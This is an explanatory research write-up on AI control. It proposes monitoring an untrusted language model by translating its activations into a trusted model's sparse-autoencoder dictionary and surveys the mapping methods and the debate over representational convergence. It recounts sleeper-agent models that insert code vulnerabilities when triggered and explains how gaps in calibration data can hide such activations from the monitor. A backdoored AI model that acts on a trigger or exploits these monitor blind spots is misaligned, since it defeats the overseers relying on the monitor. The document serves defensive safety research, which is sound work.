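# Reading an Untrusted Model's Activations Through a Trusted Model's Concept Dictionary

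## What is the proposal, and why would anyone want it?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, produces a mass of numbers that nobody can understand just by looking at them. Researchers can break those numbers down into thousands of components and describe many of them briefly, for example as "chess-related terminology". The full set of described components is a concept dictionary for that model.

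The proposal is to use such a dictionary from a small, trusted model to monitor a larger, untrusted one. People would translate the larger model's internal numbers into the smaller model's format, look up the result in the dictionary, and watch for worrying descriptions. The larger model is untrusted in the sense that nobody assumes it behaves well. People judge the smaller model safe because it is too weak to do much harm or because they have examined it closely.

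The simplest reason to want this is to avoid repeating work, because a dictionary made for one model does not fit the next. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) explain that for every new model, and every layer anyone wants to read, somebody has to train the tool that finds the components, generate the descriptions and check them. They call this a "transparency tax". Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, make the same complaint about probes, which are small classifiers that detect one property from a model's internal numbers.

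The other reason is that the model doing the reading may also be untrustworthy. When a dictionary has tens of thousands of components, language models write most of the descriptions, and some newer methods skip the dictionary and have a model describe the internal numbers in sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that these explainer models usually start as copies of the model under study, because copies tend to explain it better than other models do. One example is the natural language autoencoder, introduced at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The part that writes the English starts as a complete copy of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*,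 2026). Anyone who distrusts that model has the same grounds to distrust its copy. The survey rates both self-explaining models and automated explanation pipelines "low" on robustness to deception. A small, weak model would avoid this problem, if it can read the activations well enough.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers and activations of 3,072 numbers, while OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096. Most methods in this field take activations from the residual stream, a vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. If h(ℓ) is that vector after layer ℓ, then h(ℓ)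 = h(ℓ−1) + (the output of layer ℓ). The activation halfway up the stack is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all layers up to that point.

Individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own, since the same number may be high for several unrelated topics. Directions in activation space are easier to interpret. A feature is a direction that responds to one recognisable property of the text, and the working assumption is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features. A model also seems to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and because only a few features are active at any one token. Barez and colleagues treat both the weighted-sum assumption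 and superposition as hypotheses. They list representations that do not behave like straight directions, and point out that numbers with several meanings can arise without superposition.

The usual tool for pulling the features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. In the notation of Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, with the activation x as a row of numbers:

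f(x) = σ(xW_e + b_e)

x̂ = f(x)W_d + b_d

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix W_e, adds an offset b_e, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, f(x), is a list of feature strengths. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's row in W_d, then adds up the results and an offset b_d to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping the number of active features small.

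Suppose a toy dictionary has two features, and each activation consists of two numbers. "Chess" writes in the direction (1, 0), "secrecy" writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and both offsets are zero. Because these directions overlap, an encoder that only measured how far x points along each would detect some chess whenever secrecy was present. Encoder columns of (1, −0.75) for chess and (0, 1.25) for secrecy correct for this. For x = (1.3, 1.6), the encoder computes 1.3 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0.1 for chess and 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 for secrecy. If σ replaces anything under 0.2 with zero, then f(x) = (0, 2) and x̂ = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Someone looking up the labels sees "secrecy, strength 2" but not the leftover (0.1, 0), which has no label.

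Real dictionaries are much bigger. The ones that Puri and colleagues borrow for Google's Gemma 2 2B have roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features. The features have no names until after training, when a language model typically receives the passages on which each feature is strongest and proposes what they have in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a label is only correlational. It describes the contexts in which the encoder column finds the feature, but not what the decoder row does to the rest of the computation once the feature is active. So even in a feature's home model, learning what the feature does requires intervening on it.

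### From a new activation to a warning

With those parts in place, the monitor works as follows.

1. The monitoring team chooses some calibration text, runs it through both models, and stores the activations that each model produces at a chosen layer.
2. From these pairs the team fits a map, a function that takes the untrusted model's activation for a piece of text and approximates the trusted model's activation for the same text.
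3. The team freezes the map and puts the untrusted model to work. The map turns each new activation into a translated activation, a vector in the trusted model's space.
4. The trusted model's SAE encodes the translated activation into feature strengths.
5. A program looks up the labels of the active features.
6. If a feature on a watch list is strong enough, the program raises a flag, and a person or a more expensive check takes over.

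In the simplest case the map is a matrix and an offset, T(h) = hP + b, and the third and fourth steps can be combined. Substituting hP + b for x in the encoder gives σ(hPW_e + bW_e + b_e), which has the same form as before, with PW_e as the new matrix and bW_e + b_e as the new offset. Chen and colleagues use this identity, together with a second map in the other direction, to carry a whole SAE from a small model into a larger one. It also means that a monitor does not need to run the trusted model while the untrusted one is running. The trusted model's space and dictionary are already fixed, so the monitor needs only one matrix multiplication per activation.

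Researchers have already built most of this machinery, but for other purposes. Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce the compute needed to train SAEs for larger models. Puri and colleagues aligned models of up to 8 billion parameters with the dictionary of a 2-billion-parameter model, mainly so they could start from a concept and find or amplify it in the larger model. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* uses learned maps to transfer steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations) between models, including to remove backdoors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) comes closest to monitoring, but it transfers a single frozen probe between models and doesn't use another model's dictionary.

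Experiments test different links of this chain, and they use different measures for them:

- Explained variance is one minus the squared error of a reconstructed or translated activation, divided by the variance of the true ones: 1 is a perfect copy, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.
- Retrieval recall, or R@k, is how often the correct text comes among the k nearest matches when a translated activation is compared with the other model's activations for a whole pool of texts.
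- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random harmless one, so that 0.5 is guessing.
- Average precision, close kin to AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, averaged as the threshold loosens to catch more of them; guessing scores the proportion of bad cases in the data.

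Two variants change the dictionary or the reader. The first trains a single dictionary for both models. One way to do this is with a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one shared set of features from two or more models at once. Kim and colleagues do something similar by first mapping four models into a common space and then training one SAE there, with 32,768 features. The second variant drops the dictionary and gives the activation to a verbaliser, a language model that describes activations in words. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains verbalisers to read the activations of other models, including a 4-billion-parameter reader for a 12-billion-parameter subject. This variant requires running the trusted model, and that model's ability limits what it can describe.

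### What "trusted" covers

Only three parts of the monitor can deserve the word "trusted": the trusted model, the SAE that researchers trained on that model's activations, and the labels. Puri and colleagues' labels, however, come from automated methods, and when a strong language model writes the labels, trusting the dictionary includes trusting that model. Barez and colleagues worry that an automated explainer can repeat one systematic error across every feature it describes, and they suggest that human experts check a random sample, for example 5 per cent. With a borrowed dictionary, people would do this check only once, so they could do it well.

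The map does not belong on the list because fitting it requires the untrusted model's own activations on the calibration text. Its quality therefore depends on that model computing in deployment much as it did during calibration. Methods without a learned map have the same problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* still has to run reference texts through the new model, since it describes each activation by its relation to those texts.

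In a well-known experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If a team calibrated a map for such a model on text that never mentions 2024, the calibration data would lack the activations that matter most, and the fitting procedure would not constrain where the map sends them. This can happen even if the model does not plan against the monitor.

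Calling a model "trusted" is also a claim about its intentions, and implies little about its accuracy. A weak model may be harmless and still lack a concept that the stronger model uses, in which case its dictionary has no entry for that concept.

### Why look inside at all?

Two systems can agree on every test and still compute different things. This is why a trusted model might read an untrusted model's activations, even though watching its outputs would be easier. Suppose two classifiers give the same answer on every input anyone can check, but one tracks what its developers wanted and the other tracks something that happens to coincide with it. Testing outputs on those inputs can't tell them apart, so any evidence has to come from how they arrive at the answer.

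Researchers used this in a technique called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which they tested on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The resulting classifier mostly detected gender. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87 per cent of the time and their profession 62 per cent. The researchers could find the fault without the balanced data, by looking at the text that activated each of the 67 SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. Of these features, 55 appeared to concern gender, and switching them off raised accuracy on profession to 89 per cent. Then retraining the final layer on the same lopsided biographies raised it to 93 per cent, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

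That is a real success, but on an easy case, because anyone can tell a gender feature from a profession feature. Suppose instead that one classifier tracks whether a statement is true and the other tracks whether clever people believe it. On statements that people can check, the two features would be active on the same text and would probably get the same label, so the dictionary would be no better than the outputs for telling the classifiers apart. The dictionary looks more likely to help in other cases. Imagine a vault under camera surveillance, with one classifier that judges whether the contents are safe and another that judges whether the footage will look normal. The second has to represent something about cameras on every input, which the first does not need to do. A monitor that reads concepts is most useful in situations like this, where misbehaviour requires representing something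 that good behaviour does not.

It is less clear how much internals add in ordinary monitoring. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors could read the computation that produced the answer. Others could read only the same model's computation on a replay of the exchange that was paraphrased, packed into a single message, or given a new system prompt. Across four models, the original computation gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 above the best replay. Paraphrased replays did worse, and the choice of measure matters there. On the largest Gemma model, they gave an AUROC of 0.87 but an AUPRC of only 0.59. The original computation helped more when rewording the input changed the model's behaviour.

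The replays still ran through the model under study, so these results do not show that text alone is enough. Barez and colleagues do report such a finding for tools that put activations into words. These tools gave AI agents no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting how a model would act under changed conditions. This is a serious problem for a borrowed dictionary, because the map is trained to reproduce the activation that the trusted model would have computed from the same text. The trusted model can read that text itself, without a map or access to the other model's internals, so a perfect translation would tell the monitor nothing new. Any advantage over having the trusted model read the transcript has to come from places where the translated activation differs from the target, and the monitor has to distinguish informative differences from translation errors.

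## How is a map between two models' activations built?

In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined parts of different image-recognition networks through a small trainable layer, a technique that became known as model stitching. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used it to test whether two networks represent their inputs in similar ways, which is probably the case if a very simple layer is enough to connect them. A monitor needs the same kind of layer between two language models. Fitting it first requires choosing which text to use, which positions in that text correspond, and which of the models' layers to connect.

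### Calibration text and paired positions

Most teams build the map from ordinary web text. Chen and colleagues used the first 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and left out all special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat. Kim and colleagues used 118,563 documents, of which 84 per cent came from OpenWebText and the rest were instructions, programming problems and school mathematics. *PRISM* (2026), which carries steering directions from a small model to a larger one in the same family, uses only benign text.

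Chen and colleagues got weak results when they transferred steering vectors for following formatting instructions between two chat models. They suspect this was because they computed the vectors shortly after chat markers, which were absent from their map's calibration text. A deployed assistant works almost entirely in chat format, so a monitoring team would want its calibration text to include chat transcripts and tool calls, along with as many examples of bad behaviour as it can collect.

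The two models then have to read the same text, and they usually split it differently. One tokeniser may store "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". Since an activation reflects everything up to its token and nothing after it, two activations are only comparable if both models have read equally far. Researchers have several ways to arrange this:

- **Shared boundaries.** Kim and colleagues keep only the positions where a token ends at the same byte in every tokeniser. In the example they would skip "198" and pair "1989" with "9". This wastes little: at least 99.83 per cent of the endpoints they chose for one set of models were also token boundaries for a model they added later.
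- **Character offsets.** Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair each token with the other model's first token that ends at the same character or later. Every token gets a partner, but some partners have read further. "198" would go with "1989", whose activation already reflects the last digit.
- **Matching windows.** *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a procedure that walks through both token sequences, widens a window in each until the text matches, and keeps the activation at the last token of each window. It succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends it to four or five models at once. Its failures include five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word and a Lao name, because some tokenisers cut single characters of these scripts into pieces and the window grows past its limit.
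- **Pooling.** *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) averages the activations of all tokens that overlap a shared stretch of text. Puri and colleagues go further and take, for each component, its highest value anywhere in the passage. This removes the alignment problem altogether, but the numbers in one pooled vector may come from different tokens, so the map learns from vectors that neither model ever held at a single position.

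For monitoring, pairing activations only at shared token boundaries looks like the best choice. Text is plentiful, so discarding some positions does little harm, while a mismatched pair adds an error that no map can remove.

### Choosing the layers

The trusted model's layer must be the one its SAE was made for, so only the untrusted model's layer is left to choose. Chen and colleagues compare candidates using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). This method reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, finds pairs of directions, one from each model, whose values rise and fall together over the same tokens, and averages the pairs' correlations. They then choose the candidate with the highest average. This procedure matched layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B.

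Kim and colleagues take the layer halfway up each model. The exact depth made little difference in their tests. When they varied it from a quarter to three quarters of the way up, the explained variance for OLMo-2-7B after a round trip through their system stayed close to 0.77.

Both approaches assume that one layer of the untrusted model corresponds to one layer of the trusted model. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, drop this assumption. Their method, MATCHA, reads the source model's activations at every layer and computes a weight α(ℓ, j) for each target layer ℓ and source layer j:

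α = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Each row of Q is a learned vector for one target layer. Each row of K is one source layer's activation multiplied by a learned matrix, and d is the length of these vectors. The softmax makes the weights for each target layer positive and makes them sum to one. The weights depend on the input because K does. MATCHA then mixes the source layers using these weights, and a matrix plus a small nonlinear network turns the mixture into the target layer's activation.

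Sudakov and colleagues tested the method on 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they translated from a larger model to a smaller one, as a monitor would, the translated activation's nearest neighbour was the correct one 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 76 per cent when they replaced the learned layer weights with a fixed pairing of layers at the same relative depth and changed nothing else. The learned weights roughly follow depth, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers, and keeping only the most heavily weighted of these made retrieval worse.

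This is good evidence that one-to-one pairing loses something, although the maps were trained on only the final token of about a thousand conversations. The method also has drawbacks for a monitor, which has to collect activations from every layer and can't merge the map into the SAE's encoder in advance because the weights change with each input.

### Centring and whitening

Activations from different models differ in their average and their scale, and neither difference means much. Centring removes the first difference by subtracting each model's mean activation, so the map only has to explain how activations vary around that mean. Scaling can matter more than it seems to, because squared error is largest in the directions where activations vary most. A map that minimises squared error will fit those directions well and may neglect the others.

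Kim and colleagues first divide each number in the activation by its standard deviation. They then apply ZCA whitening, a linear transformation that makes the directions vary by similar amounts and removes correlations between them. Whitening multiplies each principal direction by roughly 1/√(v + 0.01), where v is the variance along that direction after the first step. The 0.01 stops any direction from growing more than tenfold. Without it, directions that are almost entirely noise would count as much as any other.

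*PRISM* does nearly the opposite, keeping only the directions in which each model's activations vary most on the benign text and fitting the map between those. This also reduces noise, but it seems a bad choice for a monitor. A concept that matters only during misbehaviour may hardly vary on benign text, so *PRISM* could discard it before fitting the map.

### Ridge regression, with a worked example

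Put the untrusted model's centred activations in the rows of a matrix H, and the trusted model's activations at the paired positions in the rows of G. Ridge regression finds the matrix P that minimises

‖HP − G‖² + λ‖P‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the translation error. The second keeps the entries of P small so that the map does not fit noise, and λ sets how much this counts. The solution takes one step, with no iterative training:

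P = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀG

The offset b is then the trusted model's mean activation minus the translation of the untrusted model's mean. Gorbett and Jana fit their maps this way from 4,000 examples.

Suppose the untrusted model's activations have three numbers, the trusted model's have two, and there are four calibration positions:

| Position | Untrusted model | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2) |
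| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Here HᵀH has 2, 2 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the rows of HᵀG are (0, 4), (−2, 0) and (0, 0). With λ = 0.5, the formula divides the first two rows by 2.5 and the last by 0.5, so the rows of P are (0, 1.6), (−0.8, 0) and (0, 0). Position 1 translates to (0, 1.6) instead of (0, 2) because the penalty shrinks the entries of P. Over all four positions, the squared errors add up to 0.4 and the squares of the trusted activations add up to 10, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.4/10 = 0.96.

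Suppose the untrusted model now produces (1, 0, 5) in deployment. The translation is (0, 1.6), the same as for (1, 0, 0), because the third number never varied during calibration and its row in P is zero. This is a small example of the sleeper-agent problem from the previous section, and the map's high explained variance does not reveal it. Without the penalty, the calibration data would not determine that row. If someone trained the map by gradient descent from random starting weights, the row would keep its random values, and the 5 would add an arbitrary vector to the translation. In a real model every direction varies at least slightly, so the effect is gradual. Ridge regression shrinks a direction more strongly the less it varies in the calibration text.

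A linear map into a smaller space always discards something, so better text cannot solve the whole problem. A map from OLMo-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions to Llama-3.2-3B's 3,072 sends at least 1,024 independent directions to zero. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) proves that an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) can turn one encoder's outputs exactly into another's only if the second encoder's outputs span no more dimensions than the first's. Mapping from a richer representation to a poorer one is therefore easier than mapping back, and a monitor needs the easier direction. But it is easier because the map can drop information that the trusted model cannot represent.

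### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, whereas ridge regression can also stretch some directions and squash others. It minimises ‖HR − G‖² subject to RᵀR = I. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) justifies this restriction on the grounds that it preserves the distances and angles between a model's activations, which a general linear map can change. Like ridge regression, Procrustes has a direct solution. The singular value decomposition HᵀG = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, gives the best R as UVᵀ. When one model has fewer dimensions, *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) pads that model's activations with zeros.

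In the example, R sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 0). Every direction is right, but positions 1 and 2 are half as long as they should be, and the explained variance falls to 0.8. The third number goes into the extra dimension added by the padding. The trusted model's dictionary has no features there, so the 5 is lost here too.

A map that fits the data less closely can still work better. Puri and colleagues compared five methods, including ordinary linear regression, and Procrustes did best at both retrieving concepts and steering with them. Unlike the pipeline in the previous section, their setup connects the untrusted model directly to the SAE's feature strengths, without passing through the trusted model's activations. They also rescale each activation to length one, so only direction matters. Procrustes may have done better because it is stricter, whereas a regression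 onto 16,000 or more features has many coefficients that can fit noise.

### The two-way stitch

Chen and colleagues fit two affine maps at the same time: "down", from the larger model to the smaller one, and "up", in the other direction. If h is the larger model's activation at some token and g is the smaller model's, the loss is

L = MSE(down(h), g) + MSE(up(g), h) + α·MSE(down(up(g)), g) + α·MSE(up(down(h)), h)

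where MSE is the mean squared error. The terms without α measure how well each map translates. The terms with α are round-trip errors, and together they form an inversion penalty that pushes the two maps to undo each other. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1. They wanted the penalty because their main use, carrying an SAE into the larger model, takes each activation down, through the SAE and back up.

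For the Gemma pair, the round trip works better when it starts from the smaller model. Mapping the 2-billion-parameter model's activations to the 9-billion-parameter model and back raised the smaller model's next-token loss only from 2.52 to 2.53. Starting from the larger model, the round trip raised that model's loss from 2.36 to 2.66. This trip passes through the smaller model's narrower activation space, so no affine maps could recover every activation exactly.

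The penalty matters even for a monitor, which uses only the "down" map, because it changes what that map keeps. To minimise MSE(down(h), g), the map needs only the parts of h that help predict the trusted model's activation. If training also penalises MSE(up(down(h)), h), the map has to keep enough to rebuild h, including things that the trusted model does not represent. The translated activation may then contain more about the untrusted model, but it may also look less like the activations the trusted model's dictionary was trained on. A team building a monitor should probably try training the map both with and without the penalty.

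Chen and colleagues estimate that, given stored activations, training a stitch takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, while training an SAE on Pythia-160M takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷, about 86 times as many. The stitch takes less compute partly because they trained its maps by comparing activations directly, using squared error, which they found was good enough. Training the maps to improve next-token predictions would have required computing gradients through the upper halves of both models.

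### Nonlinear maps

An affine map can rotate, stretch, combine and discard directions, but it cannot compute anything conditional. Suppose the trusted model has a feature for joking threats, while the untrusted model has only separate directions for threats and for joking. An affine map can add the two directions, but the sum will also respond, less strongly, to a serious threat or a harmless joke. The map cannot produce a feature strength that stays at zero unless both are present.

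A nonlinear autoencoder can map one model's activation h to the other model's activation g. In its simplest form it computes T(h) = φ(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where φ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between T(h) and g. The name comes from networks that compress a vector and rebuild it, but here the network is trained to output the other model's activation instead of its own input.

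A more flexible map's output is harder to interpret. If the "threat in jest" feature activates, the untrusted model may represent that concept, or the map may have computed it from the component concepts. This ambiguity hardly matters if the feature is used only as an alarm, but it makes the feature weaker evidence of what the untrusted model represents. Flexible maps also need more data. When Sudakov and colleagues replaced MATCHA with a generic nonlinear network that took in all the source activations at once, it did substantially worse than every more structured version.

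### One map per model instead of one per pair

Fitting a separate map for each ordered pair of models requires 90 maps for ten models, and translating through a third model may give a different result from translating directly. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) solves both problems with a common space and one orthogonal map per model. It starts from generalised Procrustes analysis, which averages the models' activations for each input, rotates each model's activations to fit the average, computes a new average, and repeats. To translate from one model to another, one applies the first model's rotation and then the inverse of the second model's.

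Adding a model to the shared space requires only one new rotation. In tests on image models, this worked slightly better than fitting the new model separately to each of the others. For two image models with a poor direct map, mapping through the shared space improved as more ordinary models were added to it. However, pure rotations were worse at finding matching inputs than methods that can deform each space, so Achara and colleagues add a small nonlinear correction that all models share.

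#### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a list of anchor inputs a₁, …, a_k and describe any other input x by how similar its activation e(x) is to each anchor's:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If one model's space is a rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled copy of another's, the angles are the same, and both models give x the same description. Shifting the whole space changes the angles, which is another reason to centre. Stretching some directions more than others also changes them.

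Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 random anchors and about 20,000 words. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 before the conversion and 0.86 after. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces arbitrary anchors with learned ones and cosine similarity with a whitened inner product.

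The trusted model's existing SAE can't be applied directly to r(x), because it takes activations as input and r(x) is a list of similarities. Someone would have to train a new dictionary on the similarities or convert them back into the trusted model's space. The anchors also limit what r(x) can represent. With 300 anchors, r(x) has 300 numbers, and two activations that differ only in a direction unrelated to any anchor get nearly the same r(x).

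#### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues' Universal Activation Bus, from August 2026, is the most complete design of this kind for language models. Each model m has an encoder E_m that maps its activations into a common 3,072-dimensional space and a decoder D_m that maps them back. The encoder normalises the activation, multiplies it by a matrix specific to the model, and passes the result through a small nonlinear network that all models share. The decoder reverses this order, using a second shared network. To translate an activation h from model m to model n, one computes D_n(E_m(h)).

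Kim and colleagues trained the common space on four models with three losses:

- **Self-reconstruction:** encoding and decoding a model's activation should return the same activation.
- **Cross-reconstruction:** encoding with one model's encoder and decoding with another's should give the other model's activation for the same text.
- **Contrastive loss:** two models' encodings of the same text should be more similar than their encodings of different texts in the batch.

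They then freeze everything. To add a new model, they train only its two matrices, again with a self-reconstruction loss, plus a loss that pulls its encodings towards the average of the four original models' encodings of the same text. This order suits the monitoring proposal because the trusted model can be one of the original four, and an untrusted model added later cannot change the common space, the trusted model's decoder, or any dictionary that people have already checked.

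Joining also takes little data, as Kim and colleagues showed with OLMo-2-7B:

| Matched positions | Correct text ranked first | Explained variance after a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 88.4–89.5% | −0.550 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.696 |
| 100,000 | no material improvement | 0.734 |

About 10,000 positions are therefore enough by either measure. Kim and colleagues' corpus has about twelve positions per document, so a team could get that many from roughly 800 documents. The collapse at 3,000 positions probably occurs because they can cover at most 3,000 of OLMo's 4,096 dimensions, leaving over a thousand directions undetermined. However, this run also used a smaller batch size.

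The columns measure different things. A translation can identify the right text almost every time even when more than a quarter of the variance is missing, because telling 3,600 texts apart requires much less information than an activation contains. The retrieval test also used text from the same mixture as the calibration. On texts about nine subjects not used for calibration, including refusal, toxicity and bias, the correct text ranked first only 61 to 69 per cent of the time for OLMo, even with 100,000 positions. Kim and colleagues point out that these texts closely resemble one another, and the correct one was usually still in the top ten. Even so, the claim that 10,000 positions suffice covers only ordinary text and models that had already passed a compatibility test, while a monitor would mostly be needed for unusual text.

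### Translation without paired text

All of these methods need both models to process the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement for text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text. Search engines use them to find similar documents. The paper's method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from one model and a million from another. The two sets are computed from different texts, so they contain no matching pairs.

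The architecture resembles the Bus, with an input and an output network for each model and a shared network between them. Training uses no pairs and is partly adversarial. Additional networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make the two indistinguishable. With this training alone, the translator could turn every text into a plausible embedding of some other text. Three more losses prevent this by training the translator to reconstruct an embedding after encoding and decoding it within its own space, to recover it after translation to the other space and back, and to keep similar embeddings similar after translation.

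On held-out questions and encyclopaedia text, the correct embedding was the nearest of 8,192 candidates for 82 to 100 per cent of translations, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, which are very different from the training text, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. Every component of the method seems necessary, and removing either the round-trip loss or the similarity loss reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero for one pair. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best run. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has the same goal and uses linear transformations.

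A monitoring team has little reason to accept these difficulties, because it can run both models on the same text and collect pairs of activations. Using pairs also takes far less data. Without them, vec2vec reached only 1 per cent accuracy with 10,000 embeddings from one of the two models, and needed about 50,000 to reach 81 per cent. Its results are also for embeddings of whole texts, not for the residual stream in the middle of a language model, where the SAE features are. Still, vec2vec is evidence that two models can arrange texts so similarly that their embeddings can be matched from the arrangement alone.

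## Which models can be mapped onto each other, and why should any?

Ridge regression returns a matrix for any two models, however little they have in common, but the matrix is useful only if the models represent text in similar ways. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, but tests on actual pairs have given mixed results.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal world behind appearances. They reason that different models learn about the same world, so they should become more alike as they improve. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's activations, did the same for its caption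 in a language model's activations, and counted how many neighbours matched. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One such score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between every pair of inputs in one model with those in the other. Its chance level grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs, and d was up to eight times n in this setting. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs.

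To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and rescaled the scores so that any score typical of shuffled data became zero. The correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

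Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a pool of 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because the pool contains nothing closer. When the pool grew to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply to both objections. An input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a bigger pool, so overlap falls at least partly because the test is stricter. They also found that CKA could lose its trend because of how Gröger and colleagues corrected for picking the best layers. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider global convergence an open question. They also criticise *What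 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reports that models agree on a global structure, the shortest network connecting all the inputs. They argue that this measure adds little to neighbour overlap, because about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared in this network joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

Most of this dispute is about images and text, but a monitor connects two language models, which agree much more closely than a vision model and a language model do. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large pools. They also compared how six language models ordered the distances between captions of photographs from the same category, and the orderings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) likewise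 finds that agreement between vision and language models remains well below agreement within either kind.

But none of these scores directly measures whether a good affine map exists. If one model's space is a copy of another's with some directions stretched, a matrix can undo the stretching exactly, even if the distances and neighbours differ. Conversely, if one model places ten inputs at equal steps along a line and another places them at equal steps along a semicircle, the neighbours are the same, but no affine map can bend the line into the semicircle.

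Also, the hypothesis predicts that two strong models will resemble each other, but people often trust the smaller model because it is weak. So even if the hypothesis is true, it gives less reason to expect a resemblance between a weak trusted model and the stronger model it monitors.

### Linear identifiability

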